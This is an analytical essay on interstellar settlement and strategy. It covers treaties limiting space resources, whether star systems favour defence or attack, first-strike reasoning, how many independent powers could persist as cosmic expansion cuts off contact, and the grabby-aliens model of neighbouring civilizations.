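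Proposed restrictions on resources within the Solar System range from widely accepted norms, through a requirement for UN approval, to an outright ban on owning or using them. The restrictions could be temporary, and could take effect only after a trigger such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of Earth's. Until then, companies could keep mining on a small scale, and governments would have a rule ready for when mining began to affect the balance of power.

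MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that nobody should launch missions beyond the Solar System without a high degree of international consensus. A temporary ban would give people time to work out, with help from superintelligent AI, how to govern settlement. Clear rules might also encourage other countries to stop a violator while they still could.

On Ord's figures, waiting out a thousand-year ban would lose only one part in 5 million of the reachable universe. Even the mildest race in the first contest table, in which effort soon stops helping and the prize is a hundred galaxies, loses about a thousand times as much.

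80,000 Hours suggests that governments care so little about the far future that they might support fair rules for other stars simply to show goodwill. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a dollar that arrives in 1,000 years is worth less than a trillionth of a dollar today. But a government may break a promise to follow those rules once keeping it requires a real sacrifice, especially if it could launch next month and fears that its rival will launch this month.

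80,000 Hours raises several other objections. Later decisions, or the upheaval caused by advanced AI, could erase the effect of anything diplomats agree now. Early rules might also lock in a worse system than people would have designed later. A rule that forced explorers to share everything would leave them little reason to go. Some people want to settle space to escape governments, and would see a worldwide veto on launches as the kind of control they want to escape.

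A temporary ban on settlement avoids some of these objections better than a permanent division of the stars. It doesn't commit anyone to a particular division, and people could replace it when they understood more. But it needs an end date or a workable procedure for lifting it. A single government could prolong the ban indefinitely if lifting it required every country's approval. If a majority were enough, those countries could divide the stars among themselves.

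Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. If only law-abiding countries obeyed a ban, the countries that broke it would get the stars. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected that countries would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Those agreements would be an opportunity to add a clause on interstellar missions while nobody is ready to launch one. The clause could make unapproved launches a violation, but to prevent them, the signatories would have to do the same policing as a central authority and be willing to use force against a country that refused inspection.

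## Could a settled star system be taken by force?

Settlers who win a race for a star, or get it under a treaty, still have to keep it. If attackers can take settled systems easily, early claims matter little, and one power could still conquer all the others. Under defence dominance, holding a star system takes far fewer resources than taking it. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that settlers might then keep their first holdings indefinitely.

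Hanson and Sandberg both assumed some form of defence dominance, but few people have examined whether it would hold. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) wrote that no serious strategic studies of interstellar war existed, though he suspected that the term was an oxymoron. Whether an attack could succeed depends on what the attacker wants, because an attacker able to destroy a system may be unable to capture it in working order, or to keep it once captured.

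### An attack over 100 light-years

Suppose the attacker lives 100 light-years from the target and so sees it as it was a century ago. A weapon travelling at a fraction v of light speed takes 100/v years to arrive. The defender can't see the launch until its light arrives 100 years later, which leaves 100/v − 100 years of warning. News of the result then takes another century to reach the attacker.

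| Weapon | Flight time (years) | Longest possible warning | Years from launch until the attacker learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light beam | 100 | none | 200 |
| Projectile at 0.999c | 100.1 | 37 days | 200.1 |
| Projectile at 0.99c | 101 | 1 year | 201 |
| Projectile at 0.9c | 111 | 11 years | 211 |
| Ship at 0.5c | 200 | 100 years | 300 |

The last column also gives the age of the attacker's information when the weapon arrives, unless the weapon can observe the target on the way and adjust its attack. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a colony could build a Dyson swarm in about 31 years, so an attacker who saw a few mines and workshops might be attacking defenders who can use the full output of their star by the time the weapon arrives.

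Stone, who writes on space governance and warned about secretly built Dyson swarms, argues that this uncertainty forces attackers to send enough force to defeat any defence the target might have built. The attackers also can't tell whether a second strike is needed until survivors have had a century to rebuild. The defender can watch the attack and respond with energy and material from nearby.

### Destroying a system

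A planet is an easy target because it can't change course and its orbit is predictable for centuries. If an attacker aimed the whole output of a Sun-like star at the Earth, and the planet absorbed all of it, the beam would deliver enough energy to boil the oceans in about ten seconds and blow the planet apart in about a week.

The same beam would do much less damage to a Dyson swarm the size of Earth's orbit. The swarm's own star spreads its light over a sphere of area 4πr², while the beam would cover a disc of area πr². The beam would therefore be four times as bright as the sunlight the collectors already receive, and they could turn edge-on to avoid most of it. The attacker could focus on one part of the swarm at a time, but would have to predict where each piece would be when the beam arrived. A habitat that changes its speed by one metre per second will be tens of thousands of kilometres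 from its expected position a year later.

Focusing is harder over longer distances. To focus light of wavelength λ on a spot of width w at distance L, an attacker needs an array of lasers about λL/w across. For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 km wide, the array must be about 3,200 km across at a distance of 100 light-years. An array in Andromeda would have to be 79 million km across, about half the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

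In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between evenly matched civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda. He expects both sides to have beams this precise but still concludes that an attacker would need far more matter and energy than the defender. Millidge says he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, by an unnamed critic, identifies an error of a factor of about ten billion in Millidge's treatment of how beams spread, although the critic thinks his main conclusion may still hold.

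Projectiles can steer towards a moving target. Roughly 600 tonnes at 0.99c would carry as much energy as the Chicxulub impact. In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such weapons make a first strike even more tempting than it was early in the Cold War. Attackers can strike from every direction at once, each hit can ruin a world, and the warning may arrive only just before the weapon. Branwen adds that blowing up a billion-tonne block of ice approaching at half the speed of light doesn't help, because the fragments still have the same total mass and keep approaching.

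That last claim holds only if the defenders act late. Fragments that drift sideways at 1 km per second for a year spread out by more than 30 million km, and only about one part in 25 million would then hit a planet the size of the Earth. Defenders 100 light-years away would have up to a century to arrange this. But an attacker with a Dyson swarm and a perfect launcher could send the same mass at 0.99c using about 24 minutes of the star's energy output, which would cut the warning to a year. Branwen's extreme case, a moon moving at nearly light speed, is much less realistic, because accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to even half the speed of light would take about 25,000 years of the Sun's output.

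Branwen concedes that a planet can bury its defences, use its oceans to absorb waste heat, and support bigger telescopes and lasers than a fleet can carry. He thinks these advantages would defeat any plausible fleet of warships. But an asteroid used as a weapon could carry its own buried lasers, which would only have to protect it until it hit.

Debris could help stop smaller projectiles. When a projectile moving at 0.99c hits one gram of dust, the collision releases as much energy as 130,000 tonnes of TNT. But a shell of dust around the whole system, at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and with one gram per square metre, would need about half the Earth's mass. Defenders would do better to throw debris into a projectile's path once they knew where it was, which makes early detection very important.

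Attackers therefore have the advantage against planets and the people on them. Stone agrees that radiation could kill humans over a wide area, but points out that this achieves little if AI still controls the Dyson swarm and can strike back. To destroy a mature system's military power, an attacker has to find and break millions of scattered, moving machines before survivors can replace them.

### Capturing it

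Unlike a projectile, an invasion force has to stop at its target. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's point that invaders can't count on finding equipment there to slow them down, so they need braking fuel, just as settlers' probes do. Using Sandberg's figure for a fusion rocket, stopping 1,000 tonnes of ships and weapons takes a launch mass of about 100,000 tonnes from 0.5c and 4.6 trillion tonnes from 0.99c. The slower force is far easier to launch, but it gives a defender 100 light-years away up to a century of warning.

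Even if the invaders win, they may find little worth having. The defender could resort to "scorched earth", the tactic behind Sandberg's assumption that nobody gains by invading a claimed system. If an attack costs K and has a chance p of winning a system worth V, and the defender destroys a share s of the system before losing it, the invader expects to gain only if

p(1 − s)V > K.

When s is 1, the left side is zero and every invasion makes a loss. Sandberg's argument relies on technology that can turn any matter into energy, which would let the defender waste everything. Ćirković makes the weaker claim that defenders could destroy whatever isn't part of the star. Without Sandberg's technology, the star itself would probably survive, because blowing the Sun apart would take as much energy as it puts out in tens of millions of years. Invaders who found some usable planets or asteroids could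 then build a new swarm within decades.

Scorched earth matters because a patient attacker can recover the energy used in even a huge war. If ten stars devoted their whole output to a war for a century, one captured star could produce that much energy in 1,000 years, and stars like the Sun shine for billions. An attack could therefore still be worthwhile unless the defender can destroy most of what the attacker would capture or do serious damage in return.

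The threat also has to be believable. Once the invaders have arrived, people who would rather live under foreign rule than die may choose not to burn their own system. They could leave the decision to machines they can't overrule, but a false alarm might then destroy everything they were trying to protect.

Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with "goals other than resources". A power that hates or fears its neighbour may want the system ruined, in which case a scorched-earth defence would achieve the attacker's goal. Millidge makes a similar exception for ideological wars, and adds that an attacker might be able to destroy a young or unprepared civilization with few resources.

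### Holding it afterwards

Stone counts an attack as successful only if the attacker can conquer the system and keep it. A conqueror has as much trouble controlling a distant garrison as a founder has controlling a distant colony. After a century without help, the troops or machines that took the system might decide to keep it for themselves. Surviving defenders might have ships waiting outside the system, ready to return and build a new swarm from the wreckage.

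By that standard, Stone puts the balance between two systems with Dyson swarms at about 1 to 5 in the defender's favour, and possibly as high as 1 to 20. At 1 to 5, a defender can hold on with a fifth of its star's output against an attacker that spends the whole output of a similar star. These ratios are Stone's judgement and don't come from a model or simulation. The defender would also have to maintain sensors and debris shields permanently, even in peacetime, since an undefended system could lose everything to a beam that arrives without warning.

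A ratio of 1 to 5 protects well against an equal power but not against a much larger one. At the density of matter Sandberg uses, there are about 17,000 stars within 100 light-years. An alliance that controlled most of them could overwhelm a single system even if defence had a twentyfold advantage. Whether a small power survived would then depend on what its neighbours wanted and whether others would help it.

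Stone also expects a newly reached system to be weak for about its first 20 years, until the settlers can build a basic Dyson swarm. Fighting at that stage would be between spacecraft, where he thinks attackers have the advantage. The settlers' chance of keeping the system therefore depends heavily on how far they raced to reach it. Over 100 light-years, settlers travelling at 0.999c arrive only 11 months before rivals at 0.99c, and could lose the system to them. Over 100,000 light-years, the same difference in speed gives the settlers about 900 years to prepare.

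### Would fear make war likely?

Attackers might strike out of fear, even if they could not profit from conquest. The philosopher Torres argued this in a 2018 journal article and summarized the argument in a Nautilus article, which warned that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. Settlers would develop different bodies, minds, cultures and languages, until they could no longer understand one another's intentions. Each group would then arm itself in case its neighbours were hostile, and the neighbours would take this as a sign of hostility. Scholars of international relations call this a "security dilemma", and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

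The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape such a trap by giving one authority, the "Leviathan", the power to keep order. Torres argues that no authority could do this across interstellar distances, because help would arrive too late. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), John Danaher sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Keeping the peace in space requires some kind of interstellar Leviathan.
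2. Nobody can build one, because settlers will diverge, distances are too great and future weapons will be too powerful.
3. If people settle space, they therefore can't rule out a catastrophic war.

Danaher notes that Torres sometimes seems to claim that such a war is likely, which is more than the third step allows. The extra argument for this claim is that deterrence would fail, because with billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to punish. An attacker who expected no punishment might strike first just to remove a possible future threat. Torres concludes that people should delay settlement for as long as possible.

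The argument draws on *Dark Skies* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) lists six dangers that Deudney expects from settlement. They include more violent wars, humans who become alien to one another, and deflection equipment that people could use to aim asteroids at the Earth. Gottlieb replies that bases spread around the Solar System could also stop more asteroids, whether natural or sent by an enemy. He thinks the danger of war between diverging peoples may be real, but wants to compare it with the dangers of staying at home.

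In a review of *Dark Skies*, the engineer Kenneth Roy (2020) rejects much of Deudney's case but agrees that starships could be terrible weapons. He exaggerates when he calls a space shuttle moving at a tenth of light speed "a planet killer". A 100-tonne shuttle at that speed would carry about as much energy as 11 billion tonnes of TNT, enough to cause a disaster but less than a thousandth of the energy of the Chicxulub impact. A much heavier starship, or a shuttle moving much faster, would justify his worry.

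### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković's reply to Torres begins with motives. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouring one's own kin are products of natural selection, and that descendants who copy their minds and design their own successors would leave these traits behind. This objection mostly fails, because a security dilemma requires only groups that want to survive and can't read each other's intentions. If Hanson is right about the frontier, competition there could also select for expansion again. Ćirković accepts that different goals could still cause conflict, but says Torres has to show that they would lead to war.

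His objection to weapons that could destroy whole galaxies is much better. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and at least tens of millions of years. But Torres's argument works just as well with weapons that destroy one inhabited planet at a time.

Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all settlement alike. He considers message delays within the Solar System trivial and compares those between nearby stars to the delays in ancient empires. He argues that some of the effects Torres describes arise only when delays reach thousands of years. This objection works against the advice to delay every kind of settlement, including a base on Mars, but it doesn't apply to settlements thousands of light-years apart.

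He also doesn't expect settlers to have every possible kind of goal, because a civilization that wanted to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips. The strangest goals should therefore die out. That may reduce the variety of neighbours, but one devoted to building spaceships could still be dangerous.

Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in information, supply and concentration of forces, unless one side had far better technology. Raiders would also have easier targets, since a billion stars would still be free if settlers had claimed 99% of a galaxy of 100 billion. Fanatics could spread a belief by radio with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. These points make wars for plunder or conversion look unlikely, at least until the free stars run out. They apply less to a neighbour who attacks out of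 fear, because such a neighbour gains nothing from an empty star elsewhere.

Ćirković also argues that people on Earth will probably alter their bodies and minds in many ways too, and that they could attack each other much more easily than settlers at different stars could. If diversity leads to war, he says, Torres should want to suppress it on Earth as well, which Ćirković finds repugnant. He is right that staying home wouldn't prevent divergence. Danaher doubts that isolated colonies with nothing to compete for would fight. But Torres's case also depends on the absence of a common authority, and on Earth such an authority could at least respond in time.

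Finally, Ćirković argues that if space does produce aggressive powers, a humanity that stayed on Earth would be an easy target for aliens. Torres avoids this objection in a Nautilus article by assuming that no other species can settle the universe. The objection therefore applies only if that assumption is wrong, and nobody knows whether it is.

### Striking first

The part of Torres's argument that survives best is the fear of a neighbour who might attack. Let a be the chance that the neighbour will attack one day, and s the chance that a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate. Suppose that any attack that gets through is fatal, and that a neighbour who survives a first strike always retaliates successfully. Waiting then carries a risk of a, and striking first carries a risk of 1 − s. Striking is safer only if

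s > 1 − a.

If there is a 10% chance that the neighbour will attack, a first strike is the safer choice only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. Few planners could be that confident over 100 light-years, because their information would be two centuries old when the strike arrived. But the neighbour is making the same calculation, and if mutual suspicion raises the chance of attack to 60%, a strike with a little more than a 40% chance of success starts to look safer than waiting.

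Beliefs about weapons can therefore be as dangerous as the weapons. Townsend (2020) argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that countries reject ways of reassuring each other because they wrongly believe that orbits near the Earth favour the attacker. Interstellar neighbours who overestimated each other's first-strike weapons could make the same mistake, and correcting it would take centuries.

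Defenders can lower s by scattering their industry and hiding some of their forces. Branwen suggests a fleet in deep space that listens for a regular signal from home and retaliates if the signal stops. He doubts this would always deter attack, because someone could hit a system with an asteroid from its own outer regions, leaving no clue to who sent it. That would require agents near the target. An attacker could instead launch from home, but the launch might be visible for thousands of light-years.

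Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, concluded that rational leaders should avoid unprovoked attacks because they could hardly ever be sure of success. A Nautilus article on alien warfare adds that neighbours might see the attack and join the fight. An attacker would then need to disarm every power that might respond, including some it had never noticed. Korhonen also warned that the ability to travel between stars might look like a threat, so a power could frighten its neighbours just by launching settlers.

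## When does the number of independent powers become fixed?

If defenders usually beat attackers, the powers that settle the stars first could keep them indefinitely, and their number might never change again. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Before departure, rivals live close enough together to bargain, merge or overrule one another.
2. After departure, delay prevents anyone at home from responding in time to what settlers do.
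3. Settlers can hold their systems against attack.
4. The expansion of space eventually ends all contact between distant regions.
5. The polarity at departure therefore persists.

The points about timing come largely from Sandberg. He ended his paper on settlement races by warning that groups could waste a great deal if they lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules, because nobody can enforce coordination over large distances. MacAskill made the point about holding territory in his essay on lasting effects for Forethought, and added that even after trade and gifts, the final allocation of star systems would depend heavily on the initial one. Sandberg was concerned with waste and MacAskill with which values survive, so the conclusion about the number of powers goes beyond both.

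How people allocate the stars would affect the number of powers. MacAskill considers a "finders keepers" rule, which favours whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and an auction, which favours whoever is richest. An auction with a thousand successful bidders could create a thousand powers. Under finders keepers, one country with a brief technical lead might take everything.

MacAskill follows *AGI and Lock-in* in defining lock-in as an event after which a previously open feature of the future becomes much more predictable. The feature doesn't have to stay constant. If everyone could foresee that a single empire would break into a thousand pieces, a large number of powers would already be locked in while the empire was still whole.

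### Fixed before anyone leaves

The number of independent powers becomes fixed at the launch after which nobody at home can catch the settlers or outbuild them. The first ship to Proxima Centauri need not be that launch, because it would leave nearly everyone in the Solar System, where they could go on bargaining or fighting for centuries. With a finished Dyson swarm, the decisive launch could come within hours of the first, but with slow ships it could come thousands of years later.

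Polarity could also be settled long before then. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government uses each period in power to secure a longer one. A government that can count on only 10 years might use them to secure 20 more, then use those 20 to secure another 40. Ten such periods would total more than 10,000 years. But if each had a 10% chance of failing, only about a third of such governments would last through all ten, so the risk of failure also has to shrink over time.

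Stone, who estimated the odds in a war between star systems, divides the struggle for the future into three contests. The first is for Earth, and a group could win it by controlling the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, a contest for the Sun's energy follows, and he thinks people could start building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060. If several powers remain after that, they compete for the galaxy. He guesses that the contest for Earth will settle about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing.

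Stone gives the galaxy so little weight because several powers with large shares of the Sun's energy would probably stop any one of them from taking everything. That makes his weights a poor guide to how many powers there will be. If three equal powers reach the stars together, none of them has won, but there may be three powers from then on if the argument about holding territory is right. The contest for the galaxy could therefore greatly affect the number of powers even if it has little effect on who rules everything.

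### How a small lead grows

Self-replicating industry grows exponentially, because each new factory or solar collector helps to make more. Suppose two rivals both double their industry every d years, and one starts L years before the other. At any later time the leader is

2^(L/d)

times as large. The number of doublings in the lead therefore matters more than the number of years. The last column shows how much the leader would own if both kept growing at the same rate until they had used up a common supply of material.

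| Lead, in doublings | Leader's size compared with its rival's | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 67% |
| 2 | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 | 8 times | 89% |
| 5 | 32 times | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 99.9% |

In Stone's growth model, the area of solar collectors doubles about every eight months. A one-year lead would make the leader about three times as large as its rival, and a three-year lead more than 20 times as large. If industry doubled every month, a one-year lead would make the leader 4,096 times as large.

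If the rivals' industries double at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. The ratio rises if larger industries also grow faster, perhaps because they can do more research. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to work like this, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive. For example, suppose an industry's size is 1 divided by the number of years left until a date when it would, in theory, become infinite. If the leader's date is 10 years away and its rival's is 11, the leader starts only 10% larger. After nine years it is twice as large, and after 9.9 years it is 11 times as large. Real growth would stop well before the industry became infinite, but by then the leader might own most of the material its rival needs to catch up.

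Some readers of Stone's argument questioned whether the contest for the Sun adds much. One thought Earth had so much room for growth that a leader might overpower everyone else before going into space. Another argued that any group able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that no rival with the same technology would do nothing for a year while that group grew. Stone answered that a group trailing on Earth could overtake the leader by moving into space first, since nothing on Earth could match the energy of a Dyson swarm. He accepted that the contest for the Sun might not matter much.

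The two objections lead to opposite results. If a leader on Earth grows faster and faster, probably only one power will be left at departure. If rivals watch each other closely and start within weeks of one another, several are likely to leave together. Nobody knows how fast such industry would double, or therefore whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

### Whether the first owners keep their systems

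The case that systems like these favour defenders rests on rough judgements and a few physical arguments. MacAskill notes that defenders' past advantages were temporary. Castles and trenches protected them until attackers found new weapons. For ownership to last, defenders would need an advantage the whole time technology was developing and after it had stopped.

They would also need an advantage larger than the differences in power between them. Suppose four powers, A, B, C and D, own 60%, 24%, 11% and 5% of the settled systems. A power can conquer another if it has at least a certain multiple of the victim's resources, and it then adds the victim's systems to its own.

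| Ratio an attacker needs | Powers that survive | Final polarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | A | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | A and B | 2 |
| 20 to 1 | A, B, C and D | 4 |

Stone's main estimate for a war between two star systems is that an attacker needs five times the defender's strength. At that ratio, A can conquer C and D. It then has 76% of the systems but is only about three times as strong as B, so it cannot conquer B. The number of powers falls from four to two even though defence is dominant. The example leaves out losses, distance and alliances. If B, C and D could defend one another in time, their combined 40% would hold off A even if an attacker needed only twice the defender's strength, but help from another star might arrive decades too late.

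Another objection, from a reader of Forethought's summary of the essay, is that if several undying powers with conflicting values competed forever, natural selection would operate among them, and some might choose to create successors unlike themselves. The future would then be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Selection by conquest would stop if no power could take another's territory. But a power could still create independent successors within its own borders, and defence dominance would protect those successors too. The objection is therefore stronger against a fixed number of powers than against a fixed division of territory.

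### Trade, gifts and treaties

Trading territory usually doesn't change the number of powers. France sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803, and both countries survived. The number would fall only if a power sold or gave away its last system, and it would rise if someone gave a system to a new independent group.

The sale of a star system to a distant power would also be hard to complete. A buyer 100 light-years away could pay with designs or discoveries sent by radio, but it would have to trust the people in the system to accept a new ruler. If they refused, the buyer would find out a century later, and the system could become a third independent power.

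Treaties signed before launch could have more effect. A treaty that only draws borders leaves the signatories as separate powers. If they also create an enforcer that none of them can overrule, and put it in every probe, they become parts of one singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if each keeps its own laws and territory. If the enforcer later failed, the old powers might reappear, along with some new ones.

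Stone considers a similar choice in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, an essay on dangers that could spread through a whole galaxy. One plan limits the resources any civilization may own and gives a single enforcer enough power to crush anyone who exceeds the limit. There could then be millions of self-governing civilizations, but the enforcer would be a singleton. In another, neighbours join forces against any power that grows too large, which would keep the order multipolar and make conquest harder. Stone doubts this second arrangement would last, because among billions of civilizations with different goals, some would decide to ignore the limit and combine their resources.

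### Splitting is easier than merging

A power can split without anyone agreeing to it. Its two halves may come to interpret their shared constitution differently, or value drift may lead one half to stop obeying it. Neither half has to send a message for this to happen, and they may not know for thousands of years that they have become two powers.

Powers at distant stars would find it much harder to merge than England and Scotland did by treaty in 1707. Those two were neighbours who already shared a monarch, and their representatives could meet in one parliament. Distant powers would have to negotiate by slow messages, trust each other's account of what they owned, and find a way to make decisions together. Once the expansion of space had separated them completely, no offer from one could reach another.

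A simple calculation shows how much this difference could matter. If each power has a chance s of splitting in two each year, and nothing reduces their number, the expected number after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(st),

where N₀ is the number at departure. With a chance of one in a billion per year, a single power would on average become about three after a billion years and about 22,000 after 10 billion. Mergers and conquests could balance the splits while the powers were still in contact, but not afterwards. If error correction and local enforcement kept goals fixed, s could be close to zero and the original number might last.

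The number of powers could still fall if some died out. A collapsed civilization might leave its systems empty, and a neighbour close enough to reach them could take them. If no one could reach them, they would stay empty unless new life evolved there.

Stone thinks that advanced civilizations might independently converge on the same moral views. That could make them much less dangerous to one another, but it wouldn't merge them.

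The claim that polarity persists is therefore much stronger for many powers than for one. Independent powers that leave for different regions and lose contact can never become a single power, but a civilization that leaves as one power can still split, by accident or on purpose. Anyone unsure which is better has some reason to prefer leaving under a common authority, as long as that authority can later let its members go, which it couldn't do if machines enforced it permanently.

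### When contact ends

In the far future, the comoving distance that light can still cover halves every 12 billion years, so regions one-tenth as far apart stay in contact about 40 billion years longer. The table shows the last dates on which a signal, or a ship that maintains half the speed of light, could leave one region and still reach the other, assuming the standard cosmology, ΛCDM.

| Comoving distance between regions | Last useful signal (years from now) | Last useful ship at 0.5c (years from now) |
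|---|---|---|
| 10 billion light-years | 9 billion | already too late |
| 5 billion light-years | 21 billion | 9 billion |
| 1 billion light-years | 49 billion | 37 billion |
| 100 million light-years | 89 billion | 77 billion |
| 11 million light-years, the nearest separate galaxy group | 127 billion | 115 billion |

Two-way conversation ends earlier, as Olson calculated. Conquest by ships also becomes impossible before messages stop, so for a final period distant powers could still send each other messages but not attack. For most of the time before that, they would have to rely on defence and delay to stay independent. Settlers a billion light-years away would be within range of attack for 37 billion years, almost three times the present age of the universe.

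Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated how nearby galaxies will move as the universe's expansion accelerates. Within about 30 billion years, large-scale structure stops changing in comoving coordinates. The Local Group moves away from the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster, and eventually the galaxy formed by the merger of the Milky Way and Andromeda is the only massive one within our horizon. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* estimates that the Local Group becomes isolated at a cosmic age of 175 billion years, or about 161 billion years from now, which is close to Ord's estimate of 150 billion.

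Some of the isolated regions will be much larger than ours. According to *Future Evolution of Bound Superclusters in an Accelerating Universe* (2008), superclusters are the largest structures that gravity can hold together. Each one becomes an isolated "island universe" whose galaxies keep moving inward until they form a single dense mass. Settlers who reached a bound supercluster would keep many more neighbours than those who stayed in the Local Group.

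Even if the average island held 1,000 of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, there would be 20 million islands. If people settled them all and survived, there would eventually be at least 20 million powers, however united the founders had been. Only the number of powers within each island would still be undecided. This assumes that dark energy stays strong, because regions might never lose contact if it faded.

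Powers inside an island always remain in contact, so conquest, merger or breakup is always possible. Stars will keep forming and shining for trillions of years. If the annual chance of a successful conquest somewhere in the Local Group were only one in 100 billion, there would be about 10 conquests in a trillion years. For the number of powers to stay fixed, a single ruler would have to prevent rebellion for all that time, or several independent powers would have to keep defending themselves. Polarity in the Local Group could be very stable, but powers there would always be able to change it, unlike the polarity of another island, which they could not affect.

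### Would aliens change the number?

All of this assumes that every power comes from Earth. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that humanity's descendants will probably meet alien civilizations. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent new civilizations like ours from appearing there, and last until other grabby civilizations displace them.

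The model assumes that life had to pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilization. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilizations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises in empty space has to appear before then.

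Their model needs only three numbers:

- The power n comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. They take 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as plausible.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from treating humanity's date as typical of the dates when they begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see none. Slow civilizations would cover large parts of our sky long before they arrived. Fast ones follow closely behind their own light, so most observers see nothing until shortly before they lose the chance to exist. This makes speeds below about a third of light speed unlikely.

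Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In simulations with a power-law exponent of 6 and an expansion speed of 0.5c, the middle half of meeting times falls between 490 million and 2.2 billion years from now. With an exponent of 12 and a speed of 0.75c, it falls between 190 and 880 million years from now.

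If those estimates are right, a region the size of the affectable universe would contain about 700 to 200,000 such civilizations. Humanity would meet its neighbours tens of billions of years before the expansion of space could separate them. It would also have had time to settle the whole Milky Way, so the number of human powers there might be fixed long before the first meeting.

### How much weight the model can bear

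The hard steps are the most disputed part. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills and colleagues argue that the evolution of humans or something like them may have been more predictable than the hard-steps model implies. They say they have offered a testable alternative to the model but have not falsified it. If they are right, the date when humans appeared may not be surprising, and there would be less need for a deadline to explain it.

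Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, avoids hard steps altogether. His model covers anything artificial that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and stops new observers from appearing, such as self-replicating probes. It needs only the rate at which such things start, their speed and the earliest date they could begin. If space were not expanding, and spread between galaxies did nearly all the work, the share of galaxies they had reached after time T would be

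f = 1 − e^(−X), with X = (π/3)gλu³T⁴,

where g is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the rate at which each galaxy starts a new wave, and u is the speed. Three of the four powers of T come from the growing volume of each wave, and the fourth comes from the growing number of waves. Half the galaxies are full when X is 0.69, and 99.9% are full when it is 6.9, which takes only 78% longer. The universe would therefore go from half full to almost completely full rather quickly.

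Kipping then includes the expansion of space. With waves travelling at 0.1c and able to start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full today if only about one galaxy in a million had started one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. So if most of the universe is still empty, expanding civilizations must be extremely rare. Even very rare ones could become our neighbours, though this result doesn't show that any exist.

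The answer also depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the "self-indication assumption", a theory is more likely if it predicts more observers like us. Under the "self-sampling assumption", a theory is more likely if we would be typical of the observers it predicts, however many there are. Tristan Cook compared the two in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Using the self-indication assumption, he was almost certain that many grabby civilizations lie in our future. Using the self-sampling assumption, he was about 85% confident that there are none, though that result reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

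Cook also objected to part of how Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps. Hanson praised the care of Cook's analysis but disputed this objection in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. Settling this dispute would not determine which of the two assumptions to use, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

The model also puts humanity in an unusual place, which *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds in tension with the cosmological principle that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The paper adds that astronomers could test the idea by looking for civilizations in very distant galaxies. That search would work only if expansion is visible, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* questions. Hanson and colleagues allow for civilizations that change their galaxies only subtly. If such civilizations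 exist, an empty-looking sky would no longer show that civilizations expand fast, and the meeting times would be less certain.

The estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years therefore mainly illustrates what could happen if expanding neighbours exist. Whether they do is unknown. MacAskill gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth disappeared for good.

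### Hemmed in by earlier arrivals

A civilization can lose the race to neighbours that expand at the same speed if they started earlier. Olson calculated what would happen if humanity saw two other civilizations just as it began to expand, with all three moving at the same speed. If one is 3 billion light-years away and expands at 0.9c, its frontier has already covered 2.7 billion light-years by the time light from the start of its expansion reaches us. The two sides then meet halfway across the remaining 0.3 billion, 0.15 billion light-years from us. At 0.5c, they meet 0.75 billion light-years away.

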